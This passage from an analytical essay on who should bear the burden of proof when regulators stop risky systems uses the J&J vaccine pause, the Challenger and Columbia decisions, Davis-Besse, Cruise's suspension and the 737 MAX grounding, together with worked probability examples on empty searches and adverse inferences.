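The surveys measured intentions. Jain and Lorgelly measured actual vaccinations, but with a different vaccine on another continent. Only Kohler's estimate covers American doses, and it depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened. The evidence makes a loss of 11 million vaccinations unlikely but cannot exclude a smaller loss. The harm from stopping was supposedly more certain than the harm from continuing, but it is still disputed, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to 500 lives, while the FDA has measured the harm from continuing to within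 a few cases per million.

The pause clearly damaged the vaccine's own reputation. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which willingness to take it fell from 49 percent to 19 percent within days. *Persistent drop in confidence following US recommended pause of Ad26.COV2.S vaccine administration* (Rader, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the loss of confidence lasted.

Most Americans could get an mRNA vaccine instead, which did not cause these clots, so the pause did them little harm. It was worse for people who were hard to reach twice, since the Johnson & Johnson vaccine needed only one dose. In a CDC survey, 68 percent of local programmes had been directing it to homeless people and 64 percent to people who could not leave home. South Africa also paused, but it had no other vaccine to switch to. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reports that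 the country had already set aside the AstraZeneca vaccine and was giving Johnson & Johnson's to health workers. The pause delayed that programme by two weeks as a large wave of infections was beginning.

The alternatives also affected the decision to resume Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, the CDC expected seven clotting cases and six fewer Covid deaths. That estimate compared the vaccine with no vaccine. A woman who could get an mRNA vaccine the same week had little reason to accept the risk of clots. In December 2021 the CDC's vaccine advisory committee compared the vaccines directly and unanimously preferred the mRNA ones. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not get or would not take another vaccine.

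### Protection from arbitrary orders

Governments sometimes want to stop a product for reasons other than danger, or on evidence that would not convince anyone else. Italy banned the cultivation of MON 810 maize in 2013 although the European Commission had seen no urgent case for a ban. A demanding standard of proof makes officials produce their evidence and lets companies invest without fearing that a change of government will close them down.

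A prompt hearing can give much of the same protection without leaving a dangerous system in use. An American airline that disputes the FAA's finding of an emergency can have an independent board review it within a week. On this view, the law should make it easy to stop a system and equally easy to overturn a bad order.

The best reply is that winning the hearing may not repair the damage done by a stop. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was back in use after ten days, when officials found that its benefits outweighed its risks, but most of the people who had been willing to take it no longer were. A small company might not survive even a short stop. This is a good reason to require some evidence before a stop, such as the "adequate evidence" that the NRC needs, but it does not show that the regulator should have to prove danger first. A high standard of proof also does not protect against political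 pressure to continue, because an official who wants to spare a favoured company can say that the evidence is insufficient.

### Whether there will be time to stop later

Waiting for better evidence works well when harm builds up slowly and the early cases give warning. At the pace of early April 2021, each further week of Johnson & Johnson vaccination would have caused about four clotting cases, and six had been enough to alert the authorities. Even here, a stop took effect late, because symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection and nobody could withdraw a dose already given.

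Waiting for a clear sign of danger is useless when the first one is the disaster itself. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, when it was too late to call off the flight. Columbia's managers had more time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing, and the shuttle broke up 16 days later as it returned to Earth. The Board thought a rescue or repair might have saved the crew, but someone would first have had to find the damage.

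A slow harm can be as irreversible as a sudden one if it becomes visible only years after exposure. The regulator also can't act until it learns of the danger, and at the Davis-Besse reactor that depended on what the operator disclosed.

Stopping may be irreversible too, as a defender of the default can point out, because patients die without their drugs and companies fail. The regulator therefore has to ask which mistake would be easier to correct. Officials could restart the Johnson & Johnson vaccine within days, though with some damage to its reputation, whereas no one could have corrected the decision to launch Challenger. When harm would be sudden and total, stopping later would not prevent it, so the case for continuing must rest on the system's record and the harm that stopping would cause. Those reasons have to be strong enough to justify accepting the harm from continuing.

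### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA's written procedure for the shuttle placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, so the shuttle was supposed to stay on the ground unless someone could show it was ready. Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers reviewed the certificates at successively higher levels.

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Its engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would seal too slowly in the cold, letting through hot gas that could destroy the shuttle. On the 53°F flight in January 1985, soot had blown past the first of the two seals. On the evening of January 27, 1986, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F.

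Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no data to quantify the danger.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned to the call, they described the data as inconclusive and recommended a launch. Under the written procedure, the shuttle should have stayed on the ground if the data were inconclusive.

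Lund told the Presidential Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, explained why such proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong, though right to oppose the launch.

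The NASA managers remembered the call differently. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy considered the discussion normal. Mulloy complained that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Lund had some reason to blame NASA for his own change of mind, but his account agrees with that of Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch throughout.

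The Commission found the decision to launch flawed, partly because the senior officials who made it did not know that the engineers still opposed launching. Its explicit criticism of a reversed burden of proof concerned another dispute, on the morning of the launch, about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers took this as permission because Rockwell had not said that the launch was unsafe, though someone who expected a contractor to prove safety would have taken it as a refusal. The Commission thought Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also wrote that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe". It concluded that the ice did not cause the accident.

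The written rule had lost force well before that week. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring seal failed, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row, and the top shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

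### Foam on the Columbia

NASA reorganised after Challenger, but similar habits returned. The shuttle's original specifications prohibited the external fuel tank from shedding debris, because the orbiter's heat protection was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. Yet the tank shed foam on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, as the shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to regard foam damage as something to repair between flights.

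NASA had a strict written rule that put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. Once NASA classified an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of the organisation had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. But in 1983, after a large piece of foam came off the ramp covering one of the attachment points on the shuttle's external tank, managers declared the anomaly resolved once technicians had repaired the damaged orbiter. The review documents did not mention correcting the loss of foam. In 1992, after another loss from the same place, one office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue.

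In October 2002, foam from that ramp struck one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the event as an anomaly, but programme managers declined. They instead asked for a study of the cause, due on December 5, after the next shuttle launch in November. They later moved the deadline until after the planned return of Columbia's January flight, so two missions flew before anyone had to explain the foam. The rule requiring proof of safety remained in force, but it applied only to events that managers chose to call anomalies, so their classification determined who bore the burden of proof.

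The Board considered that decision one of those most directly linked to the loss of Columbia. By the time foam struck the wing in January 2003, managers had already accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses. They knew of four earlier losses from the ramp, none of them fatal. Four harmless losses are weak evidence of safety, because even if each had carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, all four would have passed safely about one time in sixteen.

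During Columbia's flight, engineers again had to prove danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that their concerns lost out to schedule pressure and managers' belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter. The engineers assessing the foam strike wanted photographs of the wing, which might have shown the damage. They needed managers' support to get them, but the managers saw no proof of a problem and did not obtain the photographs.

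## When the operator holds the evidence

Like Columbia's engineers, regulators often have to show danger using evidence that someone else, usually the operator, controls.

That control covers collection, access, interpretation and timing. In the pump case, the company decided years ago whether its pumps would record every key a nurse presses. It now decides whether the regulator may read those records, its engineers explain what the entries mean, and it chooses when to release the results. A regulator with enough legal power can demand the records, hire its own expert to read them and set a deadline. But it cannot recover key presses that the pumps did not record. AI developers have the same four kinds of control over records of what their models do.

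A regulator can need evidence to order a stop but be unable to get it without stopping the system or getting help from an operator who would lose money from a stop. This problem arises only if the regulator must prove that a fault exists. If the lack of an inspection is reason enough to stop, the regulator can act without knowing what the inspection would find. In 2001 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried both approaches on one reactor.

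### Suspected cracks at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. A steel lid six inches thick, called the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's cooling water is under great pressure and contains boric acid, which can corrode the head if it leaks out and stays wet.

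In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around nozzles in the reactor vessel head, instead of along them. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure can eject the nozzle from the head, and the reactor loses cooling water. In August the NRC identified 12 reactors that already had cracked nozzles or were very likely to, and asked their operators to inspect by December 31. An operator that wanted more time had to explain why its reactor would still meet the safety rules.

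An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to stop the reactor for refuelling. By mid-November, the NRC had accepted inspection dates for all of the 12 reactors except Davis-Besse.

The indirect evidence of a leak was strong. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by congressional auditors, reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that Davis-Besse had one to nine leaking nozzles. Assuming no prior view of how common such leaks were, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones, gives a probability of (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 88 percent, that the seventh reactor was leaking too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage of this kind and required a shutdown within 30 hours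 of finding any.

An 88 percent chance of a violation would easily meet the "more likely than not" standard. But according to GAO, the NRC decided that leaks at other plants were not enough grounds to order a shutdown and that it needed more direct, or even absolute, proof. GAO called this a "Catch-22", since the agency could not get such proof without shutting the reactor down to inspect it.

### The order the NRC did not issue

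The NRC's staff also drafted an order that avoided the circle. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, by the agency's internal watchdog, the Inspector General (2002), reconstructed the order's history. The order was based on the missing inspection, not on proof of a leak. Because FirstEnergy had not justified running past December 31 without inspecting, the draft required it to shut down by then and show that the nozzles were sound before restarting. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the five commissioners received the draft on November 21.

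On November 27 a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. The company sent a list that afternoon. It would shut down by February 16, the earliest date it could have new fuel, and run the reactor 7°F cooler until then. It would also postpone maintenance on backup safety systems and assign an operator solely to emergency cooling. One NRC official later dismissed the measures as "window dressing", and the operator turned out to have other duties.

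The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff members met and voted twice. In the first vote they chose between the offer and the order, and three people wanted the order. In the second they considered only whether a nozzle was likely to shoot out, or something equally serious was likely to happen, before February 16. Everyone agreed it was unlikely. The NRC accepted the offer and never issued the order.

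The second vote in effect reversed the burden of proof. Under the draft order, FirstEnergy had to show that its reactor was safe, whereas in the second vote the staff voted on whether they expected an accident. A person could consistently believe both that an accident was unlikely and that the company had not shown enough to justify keeping the reactor running. One official told GAO that he had favoured the order because the data could not establish that the probability of losing a nozzle was low enough. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal the night before Challenger's launch.

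The December deadline also weakened the staff's position. The staff had chosen it for a practical reason, to give the plants time to book scarce inspectors and equipment. When the commissioners' advisers asked why a reactor that could run safely until December 31 could not run on January 5, the staff had no good answer. But any exact deadline is somewhat arbitrary when a risk grows slowly, and the same objection would have applied to February 16.

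The reactor shut down on February 16, 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, nine of them deep enough to leak. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was about an inch long and not all the way through. In March, workers found a much worse problem that the NRC had not been looking for. Boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the steel of the vessel head. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had bulged and shown signs of cracking. The NRC did not let Davis-Besse restart until March 2004.

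### Whether the NRC demanded absolute proof

The Inspector General found that the NRC had apparently, and informally, adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" of danger before it would shut down a plant. The Inspector General thought a lack of reasonable assurance of public safety should have been enough. The report also concluded that the NRC had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

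Richard Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied on behalf of all the commissioners. They accepted part of one of the five findings, mainly that the staff should have documented the decision sooner, and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve wrote that an order based on a lack of reasonable assurance does not need absolute proof. The staff would have needed a confirmed leak only if they had based the order on a violation of the plant's licence, which they had not planned to do. He also argued that a reactor with cracked nozzles could still be safe for seven more weeks. The inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks, and he thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they did not know about.

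Meserve is right about the legal test, and a probable leak is not the same as a probable accident. But the Inspector General's evidence was mostly about how the staff behaved. Many said they were unwilling to act against an operator without absolute proof of a violation. A senior official said lawsuits were so burdensome that the agency tried to guarantee a win and was reluctant to act in "gray" cases. The head of reactor regulation said he had lacked a basis for issuing the order, although Meserve reported that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts.

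FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have shut the plant down voluntarily after a telephone call if the NRC's staff had remained unconvinced. The staff therefore seem to have applied a stricter standard than the law required, partly to avoid a lawsuit that the company did not intend to bring.

### A risk estimate built on the operator's data

Without an inspection, the NRC relied partly on a calculation. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC calculated an added risk of about 1 in 200,000.

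GAO found that the estimate exceeded the NRC's own limits. The agency's guidance generally rules out lasting changes to a plant that add a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year or more, and 1 in 18,500 is more than five times that. The NRC replied that GAO had mistaken an intermediate step for the result. It said that nobody had considered running the reactor for a whole year, and that seven weeks of extra risk, averaged over the year, came to about 1 in 200,000, which it considered acceptable.

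The NRC was right that seven weeks add less risk than a year. But GAO also cited the agency's guidance on temporary exceptions to a plant's safety rules, which suggests that an added risk above 1 in 2 million is too high. The NRC's figure for the seven weeks is ten times that. NRC officials told GAO they had sometimes allowed much higher risks at other plants.

Both sides were arguing over a very uncertain number. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a critical analysis of internal NRC records, reproduces a slide from a November 2001 staff briefing that gives a range for the added yearly risk of roughly 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have left the estimate with little value. They also criticised the estimate for ignoring corrosion.

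FirstEnergy had supplied the 1 in 370 figure and some of the information behind the 1 in 50. When GAO pointed out that the calculation left out corrosion, the NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the operator, and that its staff had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the vessel head. The calculation that replaced an inspection therefore depended on the operator's account of its earlier inspections.

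### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

That account was false. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen* (2010), FirstEnergy inspected the head by pushing a camera through small openings around its base. The camera could not reach the top. In 1996 an engineer estimated that he had seen only 50 to 60 percent of the head and suggested adding access doors, but the company never added them. GAO found that the company had delayed such changes for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. By 2000, boric acid deposits kept the camera out of five of the 18 openings. The company's engineers attributed the deposits to leaking joints above the head, so the deposits did not prompt them to look for leaking nozzles.

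In September 2001 FirstEnergy told the NRC that its 2000 inspection had found no visible evidence of nozzle leakage, but did not mention that deposits had hidden many of the nozzles. In October it sent photographs and a count of the nozzles it had viewed at each inspection. An NRC order (2006) against one of the company's managers alleges that the counts were wrong and that the photographs left out the heavy deposits. Many photographs had labels naming the wrong nozzle, and several were copies of others with new labels.

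In *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the Department of Justice announced an agreement in which the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. A jury later convicted the manager, David Geisen, on three counts of concealing facts and making false statements, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. According to the Department of Justice, video evidence at the trial showed deposits blocking the inspection camera.

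The NRC did have some of the evidence. During the 2000 refuelling, its inspector at the plant saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging air monitors in the building. GAO found that they did not recognise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. More access to evidence would not have been enough without someone able to interpret it.

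### Legal answers to one-sided knowledge

Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on the party with special knowledge of the facts. In the pump case, the regulator would show that three patients had received overdoses, and the company would then have to prove from its logs that the software had not caused them.

American courts do not automatically place the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* argued that the school district should bear the burden because it knew more. The US Supreme Court agreed that the district had an advantage but left the burden on the parents, partly because the law already entitled them to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. A court might likewise leave the burden on a regulator with strong inspection powers.

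A duty to produce evidence can also fail if nobody checks what the operator produces. The NRC imposed something close to this duty in August 2001, when it asked the plants, as one senior official described it, to explain why they did not have the problem. FirstEnergy responded with letters, photographs and presentations, and the NRC relied on the letters when it let the reactor keep running.

A court can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they had been of the finest quality.

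How much can be inferred from an operator's refusal to release evidence depends on how likely it would be to release favourable and unfavourable results. Suppose the chance of a fault in the pumps is 60 percent. The operator would release its logs 90 percent of the time if they cleared the software, but only 20 percent of the time if they showed a fault. If it refuses to release them, the chance of a fault rises to 92 percent. But some operators withhold records for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. If this operator would release favourable logs only half the time, its refusal raises the chance of a fault to just 71 percent.

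American federal courts are cautious about this inference when a party has lost electronic records that it should have kept. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, not if it was merely careless.

Operators have duties to disclose before any dispute reaches court. Federal rules require any information they give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects, and the agency can demand written answers under oath. A false answer is an offence even if the plant is safe.

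The weakness of these duties is that penalties come late and only if someone discovers the truth. The Department of Justice announced the $28 million agreement more than four years after FirstEnergy's letters, and said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained from the delay. A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. If it expects to be caught half the time, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter it. FirstEnergy also had other costs, including two years of lost production and a separate civil penalty of $5.45 million, which the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) describes as the largest in US nuclear history until the new agreement.

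### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted much faster against Cruise, a company that ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with an unknown driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

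The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a meeting with Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw there ended when the vehicle first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the later movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. Cruise told CBS News that it had shared information with regulators, including video.

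On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. Its reasons included the vehicle's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. California's rules allow the DMV to suspend permits if a manufacturer has misrepresented the safety of its technology. The DMV could therefore stop the cars because Cruise's account was incomplete, without first establishing how often they would make the same mistake.

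The DMV also treated its uncertainty as a reason to act. The crash involved a car from the commercial service, but in its companion order on driverless testing, the department said that running the test cars posed an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether they were safe. In 2001 the NRC's staff had treated similar uncertainty as an obstacle to a shutdown.

The suspension had no set end date. Cruise bore the burden of persuasion, since it had to show that it had corrected the problems before its cars could return. It could request a hearing on the commercial permit and get one within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the company could still test cars with a safety driver on board. It could therefore keep collecting evidence during the suspension, whereas a reactor operator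 cannot easily keep running a reactor under closer watch to do the same.

The DMV relied on Cruise's data to judge whether the company's cars were safe, so once it had reason to distrust those data, it had less reason to believe that the cars were safe. This is the best answer to a critic who objects that the DMV punished dishonesty under the name of safety. Such a critic could argue that an incomplete video does not make a car more dangerous, and that the department inferred only that Cruise's cars "may lack" the ability to respond safely, based on one unusual crash.

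California's rules worked only after the DMV happened to hear about the missing part of the video from someone other than Cruise. Cruise's cars still kept running for 11 days after the DMV had the full recording. A power station would also have been harder to stop than a taxi service whose passengers could take another car.

### Evidence that nobody collected

The Cruise vehicle's cameras recorded the whole crash, so the DMV could demand a complete video. If the cameras had switched off after the first stop, Cruise would have had nothing to withhold. An adverse inference also fails when no record was made. If the pumps never recorded key presses, the company would have no records to produce whether or not the software was faulty, so its failure to produce them would leave the chance of a fault at 60 percent.

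Criminal law goes slightly further. The court in Geisen's case approved an instruction on deliberate ignorance, which lets jurors treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the truth as if he had known it. But the instruction applies only to people who suspect a problem and choose not to confirm it. A company that puts off fitting access doors because they are expensive may just not know what is on its vessel head. Heavy penalties for withholding evidence could also encourage companies to record less, since they would have less to hand over.

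Existing monitoring rules did not make up for the missing evidence at Davis-Besse. The plant's limit for leaks from unidentified sources was one gallon per minute, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons per minute. The NRC had also dropped its own procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes in 2000 because its staff had rarely found time to use it.

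A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring operators to collect the evidence before anyone suspects a fault. French regulators, worried about the same nozzle alloy, ordered extensive inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed, and more frequent ones wherever there were signs of cracking. The inspections were so expensive that the operators decided to replace the vessel heads instead.

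## What "no evidence of a systemic problem" means

Before an investigation ends, officials and companies often announce that they have found no evidence of a systemic problem. Such a statement can justify leaving a suspected system in use, but its value depends on the quality of the search.

Suppose the company that makes the infusion pumps announces in June that it has found no evidence of a systemic fault. Its engineers may have run the March update on test pumps through thousands of dose entries, which would probably have exposed a dangerous fault. They may not have searched at all, with the logs still unopened. Or they may have searched carefully with a method that could not work, such as reading logs that record the dose a nurse entered but not the dose the pump delivered. The announcement would be true in all three cases, but only the work on the test pumps gives a regulator reason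 to worry less.

FirstEnergy's report of no visible nozzle leaks at Davis-Besse was just as uninformative, because deposits had blocked its camera.

### How much an empty search should reassure

The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a given search would have found a fault if there was one. Let *p* be the chance of a fault before the search, and assume that the searchers never report a fault that does not exist. If they find nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

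*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If 200 of 1,000 products are faulty, *p* is 20 percent. A search with a detection probability of 10 percent exposes 20 of the faulty products. Of the 980 products in which the searchers found nothing, 180 are faulty, or about 18 percent. A search with a detection probability of 90 percent exposes 180 faulty products. Of the remaining 820, 20 are faulty, or about 2 percent.

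| Detection probability | Chance of a fault after an empty search, starting from 20 percent | Starting from 60 percent, as in the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 percent | 11 percent | 43 percent |
| 90 percent | 2 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.2 percent | 1.5 percent |

If nobody has searched for a fault, or the search method could not have found one, the probability of detection is zero and the lack of evidence does not change the chance that a fault exists. If nobody has checked the pumps' logs, someone should check them, but if the logs do not record what the pumps delivered, rereading them will not help and the engineers need another method.

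Several weak reviews can add up to a strong one, but only if they have different blind spots. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a fault, and each review has a 10 percent chance of detecting it if it exists. If ten independent reviews found nothing, the chance of a fault would fall to about 8 percent. If ten experts found nothing after reading the same incomplete logs, their reviews would count as only one, and the chance would still be about 18 percent.

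### What the word "systemic" adds

"Systemic" can describe where a fault comes from or how often it causes trouble. A software fault in the pumps would be systemic in origin, since all 40,000 run the same update. But if it appeared only when a nurse corrected an entry within half a second, it might affect very few patients, and someone could truthfully say there was no widespread problem.

A regulator has good reason to ask what caused a failure. If one pump overdosed a patient because a technician had dropped it, withdrawing the other 39,999 would help nobody. Frequency is a poorer guide, because the case for withdrawal also depends on how serious each failure is. A fault that kills one patient in 100,000 may matter more than one that makes every screen flicker.

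The meaning of "systemic" also affects how many pumps inspectors need to test. Suppose they test 300 pumps chosen at random. They would almost certainly notice a fault that shows up in one pump in ten. If it shows up in only one pump in 1,000, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, and finding nothing would lower the probability that such a fault exists only from 60 to 53 percent. They would have to test about 3,000 pumps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. After 300 tests, the inspectors could honestly report no systemic problem even if about 40 pumps in the country had a fault that could cause an overdose.

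### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that automatically pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose against the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

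Part of the cause was specific to that aircraft. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. But every 737 MAX had software that could force the plane into a dive because of one faulty sensor, and American officials quickly recognised this. According to the FAA's later chronology (2020), the agency told foreign authorities on November 6 that it would act against an unsafe condition on all 737 MAX aircraft. The next day it issued an emergency directive that required pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved, began to move without their command. The FAA also told Boeing to change the software.

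The FAA then estimated how dangerous the flaw was, in an analysis that FlightGlobal dates to December 3. *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco News, 2019) reports that the agency projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody made improvements, assuming 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years. The public learned of this only a year later, at a congressional hearing where Representative Peter DeFazio asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at once. He said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a projection.

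Steve Dickson, who by then led the FAA, defended the decision by explaining that the agency had thought the emergency directive was enough, Aerospace America reports. The FAA's figures partly support him. Its estimate of 15.4 accidents, spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years, is about one for every 14,000 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying, and the FAA expected to require new software by April 2019. On those figures, the chance of another such crash before April was about 1 percent, even if the new pilot procedure did not help.

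A 1 percent chance of losing an airliner full of people is still high by the standards of aviation, and the calculation's accuracy depended on the FAA's estimate. *The Columbian* reports in *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* that an expert panel of the US National Academies later made 13 recommendations for improving the process that produced that estimate. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel.

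### Three days in March 2019

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. The next day the FAA sent other aviation authorities a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The agency acknowledged that press reports were comparing the two crashes, but said that the investigation had just begun and that it had not received data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

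China, Indonesia and several airlines had stopped flying the Boeing 737 Max. By the evening of March 12, more than 40 countries had done so, and the European Aviation Safety Agency had banned its flights. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, responded that the agency's review so far showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify action. Insurance Journal's *U.S. FAA Reaffirms Safety of Boeing 737 Max as Groundings Continue* records both his statement and the European agency's explanation that it was too early to draw any conclusions about the cause. The two agencies agreed about the evidence, but the European agency grounded the aircraft while waiting for more, and the FAA let it keep flying.

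Boeing said it had no basis for giving airlines new guidance because the FAA had not required anything new. An airline that took reassurance from both Boeing's and the FAA's statements would have counted the same lack of findings twice.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13. *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and "newly refined satellite data" that had reached the agency that morning. According to the later chronology, the FAA had received satellite tracking data on March 11, and specialists analysed it through March 12 and into the early hours of March 13. Wreckage then indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS was armed. Together with the recorder data from the Lion Air flight, this pointed to what the FAA called a "potential causal link".

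When Elwell spoke, the specialists had the satellite data but had not finished analyzing it, and that analysis was the most informative part of the search. His statement accurately described the search, but it gave the public almost no reason to think a link was less likely than it had been the day before.

His phrase "no systemic performance issues" was also misleading in a more basic way. The FAA had known since November of an unsafe condition on every 737 MAX, and it was about to order new software to remove it. On March 12 it still lacked evidence that this flaw had caused the second crash despite the new procedure for pilots, but that is a much narrower gap than the phrase suggests.

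### Could two crashes have been chance?

Even without any data from the wreck, the FAA could have asked how often a sound aircraft would crash twice so early in its life. If crashes happen independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

The March 11 notification listed 387 aircraft worldwide, which airlines had received over a little less than two years. At four or five flights a day each, they had made very roughly 500,000 flights. If the normal rate for a modern jet is one fatal accident per 5 million flights, also a round figure, then the expected number of fatal crashes, λ, is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. If either the number of flights or the normal rate was twice as high, the chance rises to about 1 in 60.

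A fair objection to this calculation is that people did it for the 737 MAX only because it had crashed twice. If 20 new aircraft types had each flown as much, the chance that at least one would crash twice by bad luck would be about 9 percent. Also, the 0.5 percent figure is the chance of two crashes if the aircraft was sound, which is different from the chance that it was sound.

Suppose someone had initially thought there was only a 1 percent chance that the 737 MAX had a flaw causing one crash per 500,000 flights. Two crashes would have raised that estimate to about 36 percent. If the initial estimate had been 20 percent, they would have raised it to about 93 percent. The FAA had identified a flaw in the whole fleet by November 2018, and after that even 20 percent looks too low as a starting point.

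The FAA's December projection should also have made the second crash more alarming. It implied a less than 1 percent chance that MCAS would bring down another aircraft in the 14 weeks before March 10. An unrelated accident in that time was also unlikely, at roughly 3 or 4 percent. Since the crash was unlikely under either explanation, officials had reason to take seriously a third, that MCAS was far more dangerous than they had estimated.

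A good record in the United States could not have settled whether there was a systemic problem. American airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft. If they made about a fifth of the flights, and a flaw caused an average of one crash per 250,000 flights, there was about a two-in-three chance that they would have had no crashes.

### The case for waiting

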